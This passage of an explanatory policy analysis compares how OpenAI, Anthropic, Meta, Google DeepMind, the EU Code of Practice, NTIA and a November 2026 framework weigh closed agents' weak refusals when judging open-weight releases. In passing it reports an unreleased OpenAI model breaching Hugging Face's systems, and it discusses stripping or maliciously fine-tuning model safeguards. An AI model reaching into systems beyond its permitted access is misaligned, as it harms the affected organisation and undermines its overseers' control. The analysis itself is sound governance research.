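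The requirement for better protection would be hard for an open-weight model to meet. Suppose a closed agent refuses only a fifth of harmful requests, but its provider bans some of the people who make them. An equally capable open-weight model with its safeguards removed has neither protection. It could still be better protected if, for example, its developer had filtered out dangerous knowledge that the closed model retained. A closed agent's weak refusals could therefore justify a lower standard under this clause without being enough to justify an open release.

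OpenAI may change the clause. In August 2026, after one of its unreleased models had breached Hugging Face's systems, the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified Astra as Critical for cybersecurity and still linked to the April 2025 announcement of the framework.

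By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. Reviewers ask whether the protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and the access people will have to it. That test doesn't depend on competitors, but it is unclear whether the rewrite will keep the competitor clause.

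**Anthropic's** clause broadened. The original 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer bringing about imminent global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. An October 2024 update dropped the emergency requirement. By May 2025, the company could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

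Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small, which is close to Reading A. It also promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to stay better protected than the rival. Anthropic replaced this version of its policy in February 2026, so the clause is evidence of its reasoning in 2025 rather than of its current rule.

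Meta's test was the most favourable to open release. Its 2025 framework set thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and a model reached the critical threshold only if the scenario would not occur without it. If two equally capable models are available, neither is uniquely enabling, however dangerous both are. A capable closed agent that readily complied with harmful requests could therefore keep an open-weight model below the threshold.

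Taken literally, the test can miss a large increase in risk when outcomes are uncertain. In the earlier invented example, a misuser has a 0.06 chance of completing a harmful task with a well-protected closed agent and a 0.40 chance with a stripped open-weight model. The release makes success almost seven times as likely, but because the misuser might have succeeded anyway, no one can say that the harm "would not occur" without the open-weight model.

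Meta could avoid this by counting a large increase in probability as unique enablement, but Williams and colleagues found it unclear how the company applied the test. Meta has since published an *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, so the 2025 wording may no longer apply.

Google DeepMind's clause also allows the company to adjust its security levels if it judges that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks. Under such a clause, a developer could publish a model without claiming that rivals' models are equally dangerous.

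### What do governments require?

The European Union's Code of Practice sets out how providers of general-purpose AI models can comply with the AI Act. It treats safety and security separately. Williams and colleagues think the code permits a company to compare its model with open models when deciding on security measures. That comparison makes sense because protecting a model's weights from theft prevents little harm if anyone can download an equally capable model.

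They find it less clear whether a company may use competitors as a baseline for safety measures, which include training a model to refuse. The Code therefore does not clearly support a developer citing closed agents' weak refusals to justify weaker safety measures.

Publishing the weights does not exempt a developer of a high-risk model from the Code. Tse and colleagues explain that providers of openly licensed models with systemic risk (the Act's category for the models that could do the most widespread harm) must evaluate those models, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Anyone who modifies a model enough to significantly change its capabilities or systemic risk also becomes a provider. In principle, this could include someone who removed a model's safeguards, though a criminal is unlikely to comply.

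In 2024, NTIA advised the US government to monitor the risks of open weights and prepare to act, but not to restrict their release for now. Under NTIA's definition of marginal risk, weak refusals by closed agents can count in favour of a release. But NTIA used the definition to advise on government policy, not to set a test that individual releases had to pass.

Zhang notes that governments recognise restricting open-weight releases as one of the strongest available safeguards, but have no clear procedure for deciding when to use it. For the most dangerous kinds of misuse, they have mostly required companies to be transparent. California, for example, requires frontier developers to publish how they govern and reduce risk. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU Code.

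A disclosure rule makes the argument from weak closed agents easier to check, because outsiders can see which baseline a developer used. By itself, the rule doesn't settle whether the argument is sound.

### The November 2026 framework

The November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues, a voluntary guide for developers of frontier open-weight models, combines comparison with other models and limits that do not depend on them. Developers compare a new model with existing tools and closed models to isolate what the release would add, and also test it for capabilities serious enough to rule out release. They base the decision on three zones:

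- **Green:** The developer may publish the weights if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even after someone strips or maliciously fine-tunes the model.
- **Yellow:** The developer restricts or stages the release, for example by offering the model through its own service while it continues to evaluate the risk of publishing the weights.
- **Red:** The developer suspends the release because the model has crossed a line for unacceptable danger, such as in biology or hacking.

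Tse and colleagues recommend a wider safety margin for open-weight models than for closed ones. A capability that is acceptable while a provider monitors its use may be unacceptable once anyone can download the model. They also consider society's defences, so a model might be acceptable only in a society that checks DNA orders for dangerous sequences.

How closely developers examine a model depends on how it compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them gets the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuing monitoring after release. A model at the same level gets standardised tests, and one well below that level gets simpler checks.

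These tiers help in deciding where to focus effort, but they depend on a reference point that changes. If closed models improve quickly, an open-weight model may qualify for lighter checks without becoming less dangerous. The red lines limit this problem, provided the lighter checks can still detect when a model has crossed one.

In this system, weak refusal by closed agents could lower the estimate of what an open-weight release adds, because a closed agent that readily complies makes a harmful capability more accessible. But weak refusal cannot move a model out of the red zone, and it does not affect the tiers, which compare models by capability rather than by what they refuse.

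The framework also tells developers when an earlier assessment is no longer good enough. They should test the affected parts again after a material change in:

- the training data or the training after pretraining
- the model's architecture
- its tools and abilities as an agent
- the way they release it

The trigger for tools and agent abilities is especially relevant to agentic refusal, because a developer that adds tools to a model shouldn't rely on the model's old chat results. The trigger for release type also matters, because tests of a hosted model with filters and monitoring provide little evidence about the same model once it can be downloaded.

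All of these triggers concern changes to the developer's own model or release. If a developer publishes a model partly because closed agents refuse weakly, and those agents start refusing reliably a month later, none of the triggers requires a new assessment. Tse and colleagues separately advise developers to review periodically whether the cumulative growth in capabilities calls for a different release threshold.
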